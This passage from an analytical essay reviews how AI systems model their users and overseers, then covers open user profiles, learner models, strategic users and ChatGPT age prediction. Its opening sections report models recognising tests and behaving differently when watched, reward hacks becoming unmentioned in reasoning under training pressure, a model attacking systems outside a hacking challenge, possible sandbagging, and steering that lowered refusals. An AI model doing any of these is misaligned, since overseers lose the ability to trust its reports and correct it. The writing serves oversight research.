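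They also consider an evaluator who knows exactly how the AI behaves and reasons perfectly about it. Her ratings would be correct on average even if she saw nothing, so the AI would have no incentive to deceive her. They call this case unrealistic, but it suggests that knowing what the AI does when she isn't looking helps an overseer more than knowing its model of her.

### The belief that it is being tested

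An AI that behaves differently when its overseer isn't watching needs some way to tell when she is watching. Its belief about whether it is being tested is therefore part of its model of her, and probably the part that matters most to evaluators. Nolan (2025), in *'I think you're testing me'*, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests. By 2026, developers were routinely measuring how often their models did so.

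The usual method is to have a second language model search the reasoning that the first one writes before it answers. In OpenAI's simulation of programming tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Astra in six environments designed to elicit deception or sabotage. It found such awareness in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. GPT-5.5 had reached 27.7% at the high setting.

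These counts depend heavily on what models write down. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of findings from Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model commented on being tested about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6 in an automated audit. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more refusals and a change in how the model phrased them, with little change in how it reasoned about tests. A count can also be too low, as it was on the evaluations where Anthropic's natural language autoencoders detected suspicions that Opus 4.6 never wrote down.

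Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. OpenAI distinguishes "metagaming", where a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it, from "oversight gaming", where it also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test. To identify oversight gaming, OpenAI has another model read the written reasoning and judge whether the thought led to the action. OpenAI acknowledges that this judgement doesn't establish causation. Steering the model's belief that it is in a test and checking whether its behaviour changes would give stronger evidence, for the same reasons as with its beliefs about a user's gender or expertise.

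Even a modest amount of test awareness can make a good result hard to interpret. Suppose a model recognises a share $a$ of tests and misbehaves at rate $m_t$ when it thinks it is in a test and $m_r$ when it thinks the situation is real. The test measures

$$m = a\,m_t + (1-a)\,m_r.$$

If the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, its rate of misbehaviour when it believes the task is real is $m_r = m/(1-a)$, where $m$ is the observed rate and $a$ is the share of runs it recognises as tests. In one of Apollo's tests, a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. If it recognised half of the runs as tests, its rate when it believed the task was real could be up to 0.34%, which is still low. But if it recognised 99% of them, including many where it didn't write that it had, the rate could be as high as 17%. Apollo concluded that the low rates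 were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because awareness was high and testing lasted only three days.

OpenAI tried to check whether Astra behaved better than Sol because it suspected it was being tested. In a programming simulation, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. On tasks where neither model had written anything suggesting it suspected a test, the reduction was about 57%. So the suspicion Astra wrote down doesn't explain its better behaviour, though suspicion it didn't write down still might.

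Developers can also make the test harder to recognise. OpenAI showed another model pairs of transcripts of the same task, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It picked Astra's simulated transcript 42.6% of the time, where 50% would be chance. The simulation was therefore fairly realistic, but Astra may have detected differences that the other model missed.

A model that thinks it is in a test may also behave worse. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only when it correctly recognised a simulation,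 the result would be much weaker evidence that it would attack real systems. But the Institute notes that in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their instructions. A model that makes this mistake can be as dangerous to its overseer as one that knows she is watching.

Recognising a test could also lead a model to hide what it can do. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) considers test awareness together with deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A falsely low score in this area could lead the developer to release a model with too few safeguards.

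### When training changes the reading

Penalising a model whenever a reading suggests that it is exploiting someone can hide the exploitation instead of stopping it. The penalty depends on the reading, so the model can reduce it either by behaving better or by misbehaving in a way that the reading doesn't detect. Training reinforces whichever of these happens to come up first and works.

Google has measured this with written reasoning. Its report analyses a small training run, not part of any production model, that penalised "reward hacks", solutions that earn a good grade without doing the task properly. The penalty also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning.

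Over the course of training with the penalty, terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, which would have looked like a large improvement to anyone monitoring openly discussed shortcuts. Other measurements from the report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), show that solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common and that the share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

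If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 1,000 hacks at the start there would have been 1,260 at the end, and the silent ones would have risen from 112 to about 459, roughly four times as many. This is a rough estimate, because the 26% refers to features of the solutions and hacks were not counted directly.

In a comparable Google run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the absence of such mentions in the first run. Two small runs can't establish how large the effect would be in a production model.

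Williams and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they tried to stop their chatbot from exploiting users. They had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from learning to claim false successes, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect. They also mixed in standard safety training data. Even when this made up 75% of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, but the chatbot's benchmark scores improved. A developer who relied on those scores would have thought the safety training had worked.

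None of these experiments penalised a probe or a decoder. The same thing could probably happen to them, since a network can represent one attribute along several directions and a probe reads only one. A developer who trained a chatbot until its "easily persuaded" probe stayed near zero might get a chatbot that no longer judged people this way, or one that still did so in a form the probe couldn't read. Repeating the swap test with matched users would help distinguish the two, because that test measures behaviour without relying on the probe.

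A reading can also lose its value without a direct penalty. OpenAI warns that reasoning about oversight may not stay legible in a model's written reasoning, so it recommends studying this reasoning throughout training. In its system card, OpenAI reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information there. OpenAI is still investigating why. Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its reasoning better than any current model, but that nobody knew this when it came out because the test for this didn't exist yet.

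The safest course is probably to keep at least one reading out of training and use it only for checking. Even then, the reading slowly becomes less reliable if developers keep adjusting a model until the reading looks right, which is the debugging pressure that Kumar and Garrabrant described.

### Who should do the reading

A user can't easily tell that an assistant is exploiting her, because she sees only her own conversations and the evidence is in how the assistant treats people who differ from her in one respect. The weakness being exploited also affects how she reads the display. Someone who relies too much on a chatbot may accept its explanation that the entry "easily persuaded" helps it support her. Where everyone has the same blind spot, as in the booking task, she would learn more from a record of what the booking tool returned than from the assistant's beliefs about her.

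Evaluators who rate the AI's work have a better claim to read its model of them, since reading it could show them what they fail to check. Williams and colleagues note that paid raters are already harder to exploit individually, because the AI usually knows nothing about the person who will rate it. It can exploit only weaknesses that raters tend to share, unless they chat with it themselves and give away clues. But if a rater reads the AI's beliefs about her and lowers its rating because of them, the reward depends partly on what she reads. After enough of these ratings, the AI may keep those beliefs but stop showing them.

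The best reader is therefore someone whose judgements don't feed back into training and who can compare many users. She also needs access to the AI's activations and to conversations like those it trained on. Williams and colleagues think the need for such conversations restricts the job to whoever did the training, because tests on other conversations may never trigger the behaviour. In practice, the reader would be a separate team at the developer, or an outside auditor to whom the developer gives the same access. The AI should also know little about the reader, for the reasons Kumar and Garrabrant gave about independent audits. The person being modelled can still help by confirming whether she has the weakness the AI attributes to her.

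## Do people read and correct their own model accurately?

A person can confirm or deny a weakness that an AI attributes to her only if she knows whether she has it. People know their own age and job, but they are less reliable judges of their skills and motives, or of what a system needs to know to serve them well. In one early test, people got worse results from a system when they could edit its profile of their interests than when the profile was hidden from them.

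### The YourNews experiment

YourNews was a personalised news site built at the University of Pittsburgh. It recorded which articles someone opened and made a profile from the most important words in them, such as "spinach" and "coli" during an outbreak of food poisoning. If $u$ holds the weights of the words in the profile and $d$ the weights of the words in a new article, the article's score was

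$$\text{score} = \frac{u \cdot d}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert d \rVert},$$

which is 1 when the two use the same words in the same proportions and 0 when they share none. The site then lowered the scores of older articles.

The profile appeared beside the news, with the most important words in the largest type. Users could click a word to remove it, click again to restore it, or type in a new one. The ranking changed at once, so they could see what each edit did.

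In *Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems*, Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues (2007) asked ten graduate students to act as information analysts and collect articles for two reports, one on school shootings and one on contaminated food. Each student used the editable profile for one topic. For the other, they used a version of YourNews that built the same kind of profile but hid it. Annotators had rated the articles for relevance, so the researchers could measure each report's precision (the share of its articles that were relevant) and recall (the share of the main events it covered).

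| Measure | Hidden profile | Editable profile |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of the reports | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Recall, school shootings | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Recall, contaminated food | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The site's recommendations were also worse with the editable profile. With the hidden profile, an average of more than 90% of the top 20 articles were relevant in the second session, compared with about 71% across the ten students with the editable one.

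The students' ratings did not reflect this. They were equally confident in both versions' ability to find useful information (3.75 out of 5), and they rated their overall experience a little higher with the editable profile, though the difference was not significant. Ahn and colleagues suspect that the students couldn't tell good recommendations from bad ones. They cite an earlier study by Waern in which editing improved poor or incomplete profiles but usually damaged good ones. Waern's participants had to wait to see the effect of a change, and Ahn and colleagues had expected immediate feedback to solve the problem.

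### Were the edits to blame?

The students who edited most got the worst recommendations. For the school shootings, each additional edit went with a drop of about 4 percentage points in the precision of the top 20, and a straight line fitted the five students' results very closely ($R^2 = 0.94$). But one student made 16 edits and got a precision of 0.30, while the other four made zero to seven edits and got 0.84 to 1. Without that student, the drop was about 2 points per edit. For contaminated food, the relationship was weak ($R^2 = 0.16$).

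Ahn and colleagues also report that removing a word seemed to do about four times as much harm as adding one. They got this figure by counting each removal as several additions and choosing the number that fit best. Only five students removed any words, and the student with 16 edits made 15 of the 29 removals, so the estimate is very unreliable.

Poor recommendations may also have caused the editing. The heaviest editor's precision was already below 0.4 when the second session began, and someone who sees a page of irrelevant articles has more reason to change the profile. The student may have caused that low precision by editing in the first session, but the published counts don't show when each edit was made.

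In a sister study, *NewsMe*, Wongchokprasitti and Brusilovsky (2007) gave 20 graduate students a profile made of whole articles, which they could move between a "tracked" list and a blacklist. The editable and non-editable versions didn't differ significantly, partly because hardly anyone edited. The heaviest editor on each topic again had the lowest precision. But in the last stage of one topic, two students who had changed nothing had precision of 6.0% and 4.9%, almost as low as the editor's 4.4%, so recommendations can evidently go badly wrong even when the user edits nothing.

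The comparison between hidden and editable profiles is better evidence than the count of edits because the researchers assigned the versions at random, but it included only ten people. A sensible edit could also plausibly make the recommendations worse. Many students complained that news they had already read kept appearing at the top of the list. Suppose the profile gives "school" a weight of 1 and "shooting" a weight of 2, and a student who is tired of repeats removes "shooting". The table shows the effect on two unread articles, each of which uses its two words equally often.

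| Profile | Article on a new school shooting | Article on a school budget |
|---|---|---|
| "school" 1, "shooting" 2 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| After removing "shooting" | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| After adding "police" (weight 1) instead | 0.87 | 0.29 |

The removal pushes the repeats down, as the student wanted, but the site can no longer distinguish news of the new shooting from news of the budget. The unhelpful addition doesn't change the order. The student wanted to tell the site "I've read this already", which a list of words can't express.

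Precision gives full credit for a relevant article that the student has already read, so an edit that pushed repeats down could lower the score and still be useful. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that better handling of repeats might change their result. But the students' reports also covered fewer events when the profile was editable, which is harder to explain away.

### A profile on a map

Ahn (2010), of the Pittsburgh group, speculated in *Adaptive Visualization for Focused Personalized Information Retrieval* that edits had fitted the YourNews profile too closely to the student's interests at that moment. His later system, Adaptive VIBE, displayed the profile and the search results together on a map. When a user dragged a profile term such as "Halliburton" across the screen, related documents moved with it and the others stayed put. Users could therefore see which documents a term affected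 before deciding what to do with it.

One version also used the names of people, places and organisations as profile entries instead of single words. In Ahn's user study, the map made personalised search more precise and helped people find more varied information, and the named entries made their saved notes more precise.

Ahn and Brusilovsky (2015) presented this approach as an answer to the earlier findings of harm. They combined a profile made of concepts with a map of search results that users could manipulate, and concluded from a user study that such an open profile can benefit personalised search. This shows that harm isn't inevitable, but the users' corrections may not have produced the benefit, since the map may help people find documents even if they never touch the profile.

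How well people correct a model also depends on the task. Ahn and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Koenemann and Belkin in which people searched about 15% better when they could see and change the extra words that a search engine had added to their query. Someone editing a query knows what she is looking for and can check the results immediately. A profile is much harder to check, because it has to work for articles that nobody has written yet.

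### When the system may know better

A reader who disagrees with a news site's model of her interests is probably right, but a student may well be wrong when she disagrees with a tutoring system's estimate of whether she understands algebra. Researchers have studied students' disagreements with these estimates for decades through open learner models, which show students the system's estimate of them.

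*Students' Understanding of Their Student Model* (Long and Aleven, 2011) surveyed 47 high-school students who had used a mathematics tutor for at least three years. The tutor had a skillometer, with one bar for each skill. Most students looked at the bars after every problem, and 30 of the 47 sometimes disagreed with them.

For 35 of the students, the researchers picked one skill that the tutor had rated as probably mastered and one that it had rated as probably not mastered. The students rated themselves 4.97 out of 7 on the first and 5.16 on the second. The difference was not significant, and it ran slightly in the opposite direction from the tutor's ratings. When asked whether they were good at each skill, 24 students said yes for the first and 25 for the second.

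In the cooperative games described earlier, an edit is one more piece of evidence about the person, and these figures allow a rough estimate of what it is worth. Suppose the tutor puts the chance that a student has mastered a skill at 40%, and she changes the entry to "good at this". By Bayes' rule, the new estimate should be

$$\frac{0.4 \times \frac{24}{35}}{0.4 \times \frac{24}{35} + 0.6 \times \frac{25}{35}} \approx 0.39.$$

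Her correction should barely change the estimate. A tutor that fully accepted it would raise the estimate to 100% and stop giving her practice she may need.

This calculation assumes that the tutor's estimates of the students' skills were accurate. Long and Aleven think that is reasonable, given how much research went into the tutor, but they offer another explanation for the mismatch. The survey used the same short skill names as the display, and the students' teacher said that some of these confused even her. The students may have known what they could do without knowing which bar described it. In that case the remedy is clearer names, perhaps with an example problem for each.

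The bars also seem to have replaced the students' own judgement. The teacher wrote that students cared about turning the bars yellow but not about "what the bars mean or say". Students who disagreed with the bars were no more likely to reflect on what they had learned. Long and Aleven suggested asking students to assess themselves before they look at the bars.

Conati and colleagues describe a later tutor that does this. Students rate their own knowledge of each skill, then watch the bars move to the system's estimate and see how far off they were. Conati and colleagues report that it significantly improved learning, but the full results are more mixed. Across two classroom experiments with 302 students, the display helped overall in the smaller one, but in the larger one it helped only when students also had a say in which problem came next. That makes some sense, since students who can't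 choose what to practise have little use for knowing where they are weak.

People may also judge themselves more accurately over time. *Supporting knowledge monitoring ability* followed university students through two semester-long courses in programming and databases. The students became better at judging what they knew, whether or not their display compared them with classmates, but only those who saw the comparison became better at judging how they ranked. A semester's study could partly explain the first improvement, but the second suggests that people learn to judge what a display gives them feedback on.

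A recent review is more positive about these displays than the individual experiments are. Robles Mucho, Andrade-Girón and colleagues (2026), in *Open learner models and pedagogical strategies in higher education*, examined 26 studies and found reports of better self-awareness, motivation and autonomy. They included only studies that combined the display with a teaching strategy, such as goal setting, and they didn't pool effect sizes, so the review can't show what a display achieves alone. They say students using editable models particularly need support to protect them from misjudgement and overconfidence. They found better self-assessment with "negotiable" models, where the student states how confident she is and the system adjusts its estimate or discusses the difference with her.

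### Readings that would fit anyone

People can misread a profile by missing a wrong entry, or by accepting one that is too general to describe them in particular. In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test and later handed each of them what looked like an individual result. Every student got the same text, which Forer had taken largely from an astrology book. On average, they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5.

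Software can produce the same reaction. In 2017, Aaron Springer, Victoria Hollis and Steve Whittaker described an experiment with a program that supposedly judged how positive or negative people's writing about their emotions was. It responded at random, but users came to trust it. People who expect a system to be intelligent can usually find something in their own writing that justifies its judgment.

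So when people say that a profile is accurate, the useful comparison is with how they would rate a profile of somebody else:

$$D = \text{average rating of own profile} - \text{average rating of a stranger's profile}.$$

In Forer's class, $D$ was zero by design, although the ratings were high. Monteiro and colleagues' participants judged 77.2% of the inferences about them accurate. If they would also have judged 60% of the inferences about a stranger to be true of themselves, only about 17 percentage points would reflect what the software had learned about them. Many of the inferences about participants were specific and came with links to their own messages, so they might have accepted far fewer than 60% of a stranger's, but nobody measured this.

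Language models are good at writing text that invites this mistake. Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, tested Tempo, a program that takes screenshots of a person's computer use and has a language model infer their long-term goals. Fourteen people ran it for a week, then rated the goals without knowing which version of the program had written them. They gave 80% of the full version's goals a clearly positive rating for accuracy. One participant said the goals felt as if they came "from someone who knew me".

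The full version had an advantage because participants had filled in a form beforehand about their roles, worries and priorities. Without the form, the share of goals that people rated as accurate was almost the same (79%), but the share that they said captured something that mattered to them fell from 87% to 73%. Some of the apparent insight may have been the program repeating participants' own answers. One participant complained that the program had read too much into "mundane actions" because of the form, and another pointed out that they weren't becoming a software engineer.

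Sapkota and colleagues report that several participants accepted goals without looking at the evidence because they found part of the program's output validating. All the versions described the participant's own week, so the study doesn't show how a stranger's goals would have scored. The participants had also agreed to a week of screen recording, so they may have been more willing than most people to believe the results.

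An evaluator could make the same mistake with an AI's model of her. Almost anyone who reviews reports for a living would find "sometimes trusts a well-organised report too readily" perceptive. A claim like "misses about two in five errors in date handling" is far more useful because it could turn out to be false.

### Labels that change the person

A profile can also become accurate because the person has read it. Christopher Summers, Robert Smith and Rebecca Walker Reczek reported four experiments in 2016 on advertisements that people believed a company had chosen for them based on their online behaviour. People took the advertisement as a description of themselves and shifted their self-image towards it, which affected what they intended to buy. This happened only when the description had some plausible connection to their past behaviour.

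That condition would often hold for an assistant's user model, since the assistant draws it from the user's own conversations. The student the system took for a novice might read the label, decide it was probably right, and start asking simpler questions. The assistant would then have better evidence for "novice" than it had at the start. No experiment reviewed here has followed such a loop with a chatbot, but one of Tempo's participants came close to describing it. The participant said the program had described them in words they would never have chosen but "should consider using in the future".

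This makes a user's agreement with a label weaker evidence of its accuracy than it seems. If she agrees with the label a month after first seeing it, she may be reporting what she has since come to believe. Developers who want to check a user model's accuracy should therefore collect people's descriptions of themselves before showing them the model. TalkTuner's participants trusted the chatbot more when its model of them seemed correct, so coming to believe a label could also lead people to trust the chatbot more than they should.

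### What makes a correction more likely to help

YourNews let users see the words, undo any edit and see its effect immediately, which are all features that designers usually recommend, but users had no way to tell whether the new ranking was better. Adaptive VIBE partly addressed this by showing which documents each term affected. An assistant could go further. Before saving a change from "novice" to "expert", it could show the user how it would answer two or three of her recent questions under each setting. She can probably tell which explanation of scheduling she would rather read, even though she may not know how expert she is.

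People also correct a profile more easily when they can see how the system reached it. Tempo's participants edited their goals in two displays. One attached raw screenshots to each goal. The other linked each goal to the activities behind it, then to single actions, then to the screenshots. With the second display, 93% said they could understand why the program had inferred each goal, compared with 43% with the first. The displays contained goals from different versions of the program, so goal quality may explain some of the gap. But the comments suggest that showing the steps between the goal and the screenshots also helped. One participant looking at the screenshots said, "I don't know how to edit the goal based on what you've captured."

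The trail takes time to read. Two of the fourteen participants preferred the screenshots, one of them because that display was simpler, and Guerra (2018) found a similar trade-off between detail and complexity in displays for students. The trail also helps only people who follow it, and the participants who felt flattered often didn't.

People can recognise a mistake without knowing how to correct it. A Tempo participant who knew that a goal was wrong couldn't say what the right one was, and wanted the program to offer alternatives. This is a reason to let people mark an entry as wrong without making them write a new one. When a user does edit a goal, Tempo keeps her wording and blocks its own later inferences from changing it, which prevents the system from writing a mistake back into her profile. That seems right for a goal or a dietary restriction, because the user has the final say on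 what she wants. But for a skill, it would also preserve any misjudgement of her own ability, so it is safer to record both her view and the system's and look for more evidence, as negotiable models do.

None of these studies tested developers or evaluators correcting an AI's beliefs about them. The closest participants were the Pittsburgh students who played information analysts. Ahn and colleagues mention that professional analysts they had worked with also struggled to understand how personalisation worked. Professional experience probably doesn't make someone a good judge of her own blind spots, since a reviewer who knew which errors she was missing would catch them.

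The error rate in the off-switch example is the hardest case. If the AI believes that its overseer is wrong 25% of the time and she believes it is 5%, neither opinion should settle the matter, but they could use a test. She first writes down her own estimate, as the students did with their skills, and then reviews 40 cases whose correct answers a colleague already knows. At an error rate of 25%, she would get about ten wrong, and the chance of two or fewer would be roughly 0.1%. If she gets two wrong, the AI has good reason to lower its estimate without her editing the number herself. The cases have to resemble her real work, including the kinds of error she is most likely to miss, so somebody else should choose them.

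## Do people game a model they can see?

If an overseer wants the AI to have her correct error rate, a test on 40 cases with known answers can settle it. But she may prefer the AI to have a wrong figure. An evaluator who is tired of having her decisions questioned has a reason to look more reliable than she is, and a student has a reason to look more advanced if the AI gives full solutions only to advanced students.

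Suppose the student from the first section changes "novice" to "expert" in the profile. If the student is an expert, this is a correction. If the student is a beginner who wants difficult answers and can only ask for them by changing the label, the entry is now false, but the student is expressing a preference about treatment. Now suppose the university has set the assistant to give beginners hints and experts full solutions, and a beginner makes the edit to get something to hand in. That edit is deception because it plants a false belief to get something the university would refuse if it knew the truth.

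The edited profile looks the same in each case, so the developer can't tell from a log of edits which one happened. It would help if the page had separate entries for the student's level and the difficulty of the answers. The ambitious beginner could then leave "novice" alone and ask for harder answers. Those who still had a reason to lie about their level would mainly be students who wanted something the university wouldn't knowingly give them.

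### Teaching a music player

People do change their behaviour to influence what a system learns about them. The best evidence comes from Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024). *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* recruited 750 people to use a music player built for the study. It analysed 657 of them, excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or gave extreme results. Participants listened to songs in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart each one.

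Before the second session, the researchers told one randomly chosen group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another that it would give more weight to listening time, and told a third nothing. In fact the player chose every song at random, so the music couldn't explain any difference between the groups. People in the "likes" group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 in the "listening time" group. The ratio is about 1.8, though the paper's abstract gives it as 1.9.

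The researchers had also told half the participants at the start that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and told the other half that the study was about the general public's taste. Those expecting recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skipped 3.0 more songs within five seconds, and clicked the player's other controls 6.9 more times. Nobody had mentioned those other controls, so participants weren't simply following hints in the instructions.

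If people use likes to get better recommendations, learning that the algorithm uses likes should matter most to those who expect recommendations. Cen and colleagues were surprised to find no strong evidence of this. The experiment shows that people respond to what they hear about the algorithm and to the prospect of recommendations, but it is less clear that they deliberately use what they hear to get better recommendations.

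In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants described doing this on real platforms. The figure is rough, because ChatGPT sorted the written answers in ten separate sessions and the results had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated in order to get more punk, so the false rating expressed a real taste. Another gave likes to things they disliked on YouTube, and dislikes to things they liked, to be "purposefully unpredictable". The platforms had no reason to refuse what either participant wanted.

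The experiment told people how the algorithm learns, but not what it had inferred about them. Showing them those inferences might reduce this behaviour, since they could correct an entry directly instead of through likes. It might also encourage the behaviour, since they could check whether a false signal had worked.

### When a false signal helps both sides

The experiment builds on a theory from *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023). In it, a "naive" user does whatever is best at the moment, while a "strategic" user also considers how the platform will respond later. Suppose liking a cat video is worth 1 to someone now, but makes each of the next five recommendations worth 0.4 less because the platform recommends more cat videos. A naive user likes the video, but a strategic user withholds the like because its overall value is $1 - 5 \times 0.4 =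 -1$. The platform then wrongly infers that the strategic user doesn't care for cat videos.

Such a falsehood can benefit the platform too. Suppose a viewer enjoys 80% of a platform's horror films and 20% of its comedies, and the platform can represent people only as horror fans, comedy fans or fans of both. If the viewer clicks on everything they enjoy, the platform classes them as a fan of both, recommends equal numbers of horror films and comedies, and gets clicks on half of its recommendations. If they ignore every comedy, it recommends almost only horror films and gets clicks on nearly 80%.

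This causes problems when the platform changes its algorithm, for example to show less disturbing content. In its records, this viewer never clicks on comedies, so it will wrongly predict that they will ignore the new recommendations. Cen and colleagues prove that data from strategic users can mislead a platform in this way. They also show that a richer set of user types, which normally improves the platform's predictions, can make the platform worse off.

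A convenient false entry in an assistant's profile carries the same risk. The beginner who wrote "expert" to get harder answers might later ask how to free up disk space, and the assistant might suggest a command that deletes files and leave out the warning it gives novices.

Platforms sometimes respond by switching to signals people don't know about, such as how fast they scroll, which works until people find out. One participant in the music study already clicks away quickly from anything uninteresting so that the algorithm won't count lingering as interest. The 2023 theory paper recommends designing algorithms that give people no reason to strategise, and suggests offering a choice of algorithms and ways to give feedback. A separate setting for the difficulty of answers is a small example.

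### When the label decides who gets what

More choice doesn't help when the two sides want different outcomes. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe this as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule $f$ that accepts people (+1) or rejects them (−1) on the basis of their features $x$. The Contestant can change $x$ to $x'$ at a cost $c(x, x')$, and chooses the $x'$ that maximises

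$$f(x') - c(x, x').$$

Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so the Contestant changes $x$ if doing so costs less than 2. The Jury wants its verdict to be right about the original $x$.

Their example is a school that knows that children from homes with many books tend to do well. If it uses this to choose pupils, parents can buy books nobody reads. Suppose the school wants children whose homes have at least 100 books, and books cost enough that a family will buy at most 39 to get in. If the school asks for 100 books, it admits everyone who started with 61 or more. If it asks for 139, it admits exactly the families who started with 100 or more, but some of them have to buy books they don't want.

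Raising the bar works only because books cost money. Anyone can type "expert" for free, so the entry stops being informative once it unlocks something everyone wants. Suppose 40% of the students labelled "novice" are really experts, and half of those experts correct the label. If only 5% of the real novices also change it, an edited profile is right 87% of the time. If "expert" unlocks full solutions and half the real novices change it too, an edited profile is right only 40% of the time. That is the same as the share of experts among all students labelled "novice", so the university learns nothing from the edit.

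Hardt and colleagues' method accounts for gaming in advance, as the school does when it asks for 139 books. On spam data from a Brazilian social network, the method was more accurate than a standard classifier, even when there was only a little gaming and the method's assumptions about how hard it is to game were somewhat wrong.

People don't always want the most favourable verdict. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, point out that someone using a search engine or a recommender usually wants its predictions to be correct, and that "not all strategic behavior is gaming". In the case they model, people change their features to get the prediction they believe is right, so the system should explain its model as clearly as it can to make those changes more useful. People can still be wrong about themselves, so an honest edit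 can do harm, as the YourNews experiment suggested. The paper's user responses were simulated, so its results don't show how often real users and systems want the same thing.

A user and her assistant probably share an interest in keeping most of its records about her accurate, such as those on her job or diet. Their interests conflict over entries that determine what she is allowed to have.

### Age prediction in ChatGPT

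One such entry is the user's age group. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), ChatGPT began predicting in January 2026 whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18. Those accounts get more safeguards, including restrictions on romantic and violent roleplay. Adults misclassified as minors have a reason to contest the prediction, and some teenagers would want to be classified as adults.

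OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a help page, lists some of the signals OpenAI uses to predict a user's age: the general topics they discuss, the times of day they use ChatGPT, how they use the account and how long it has existed. The settings page shows users the resulting age category but doesn't let them edit their date of birth. An adult moved to the teen version can appeal by giving Persona, an outside company, a live selfie or an identity document. Persona deletes these within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an estimated age. Once someone has verified their age, OpenAI stops predicting it.

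Requiring a selfie or a passport makes lying harder than requiring a click, but honest adults have to provide one too. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teen version. Many of them minded the extra step less than having to hand over more personal details because a chatbot had misjudged their age. Verification isn't available for every account, and in late 2026 a fault in the mobile app showed the option to people who couldn't use it. OpenAI also accepts objections by e-mail.

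The system also mistakes minors for adults. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that it did so about 12% of the time.

A later test went much worse. For Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds' and then posed as young teenagers. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. None of the accounts moved to the teen version, even after the testers said they were 13. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, quotes one of the replies: "At 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing."

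If the system missed each account independently 12% of the time, the chance of missing even three would be under 0.2%, so the two figures probably measure different things. Real teenagers' accounts may have months of history, while the testers' accounts were probably new.

The language model's replies drew on the user's age, which it had picked up from the conversation, but the system that controls the safeguards still classed the account as an adult's. A parent who read the chats could easily have concluded that the safeguards were on. Giving a false age at sign-up was enough to keep them off, so the testers hadn't needed to fool the age prediction.

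### What an overseer could gain

An evaluator or developer may have more power over an AI than a ChatGPT user has, including the power to write its entry about them. None of these experiments gave such a person a reason to mislead the AI, so the concern that they might do so rests mainly on argument.

The simplest thing she could gain is fewer objections. Suppose an evaluator and an AI disagree about whether a safety test is sound. On questions like this, the AI is right 85% of the time and she is right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Exactly one of them is right now, and the chance that it is the AI is

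$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.25}{0.85 \times 0.25 + 0.15 \times 0.75} \approx 0.65.$$

The AI should therefore object. If her profile lists her as right 95% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.23, and the AI accepts her verdict. She finishes her work faster, but her verdict is wrong in about two out of three of these disagreements.

Whether she has a reason to do this depends on who loses money from the mistakes. If the AI is managing her own savings, a flattering profile would cost her money. If her employer bears the losses and judges her by how many reviews she finishes, the profile helps her. An organisation can have similar motives. The 2023 theory also covers hiring platforms that learn an employer's preferences from whom it interviews and hires. An employer that wanted to look open-minded could interview people it had no intention of hiring.

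There is evidence for parts of this argument. Holmov and colleagues got a language model to refuse fewer harmful requests by directly changing its activations so that it represented the user as benign, so an AI's beliefs about someone can be worth changing. Editing a written profile might have much less effect. The music experiment shows that people will adjust their behaviour for a reward as small as better song recommendations. To test the whole argument, researchers could pay reviewers for each review they finish, let them edit the AI's estimate of their reliability, and compare the edited estimates with the reviewers' measured error rates.

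Evaluators already mislead AI systems about whether anyone is testing them, for instance with OpenAI's simulated programming tasks and the AI Security Institute's hacking challenges. This is deception by the definition above, because the evaluator wants to see behaviour that the AI might not show if it knew the truth. It still seems justified, because a test that the AI recognises may reveal little.

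Still, staging situations has a drawback similar to that of withholding a like. An AI that learns its overseers stage situations has some reason to doubt that a real one is real. Some models have already mistaken real environments for simulated ones, although nobody has shown that staged tests caused this.

### Whether hiding the model would help

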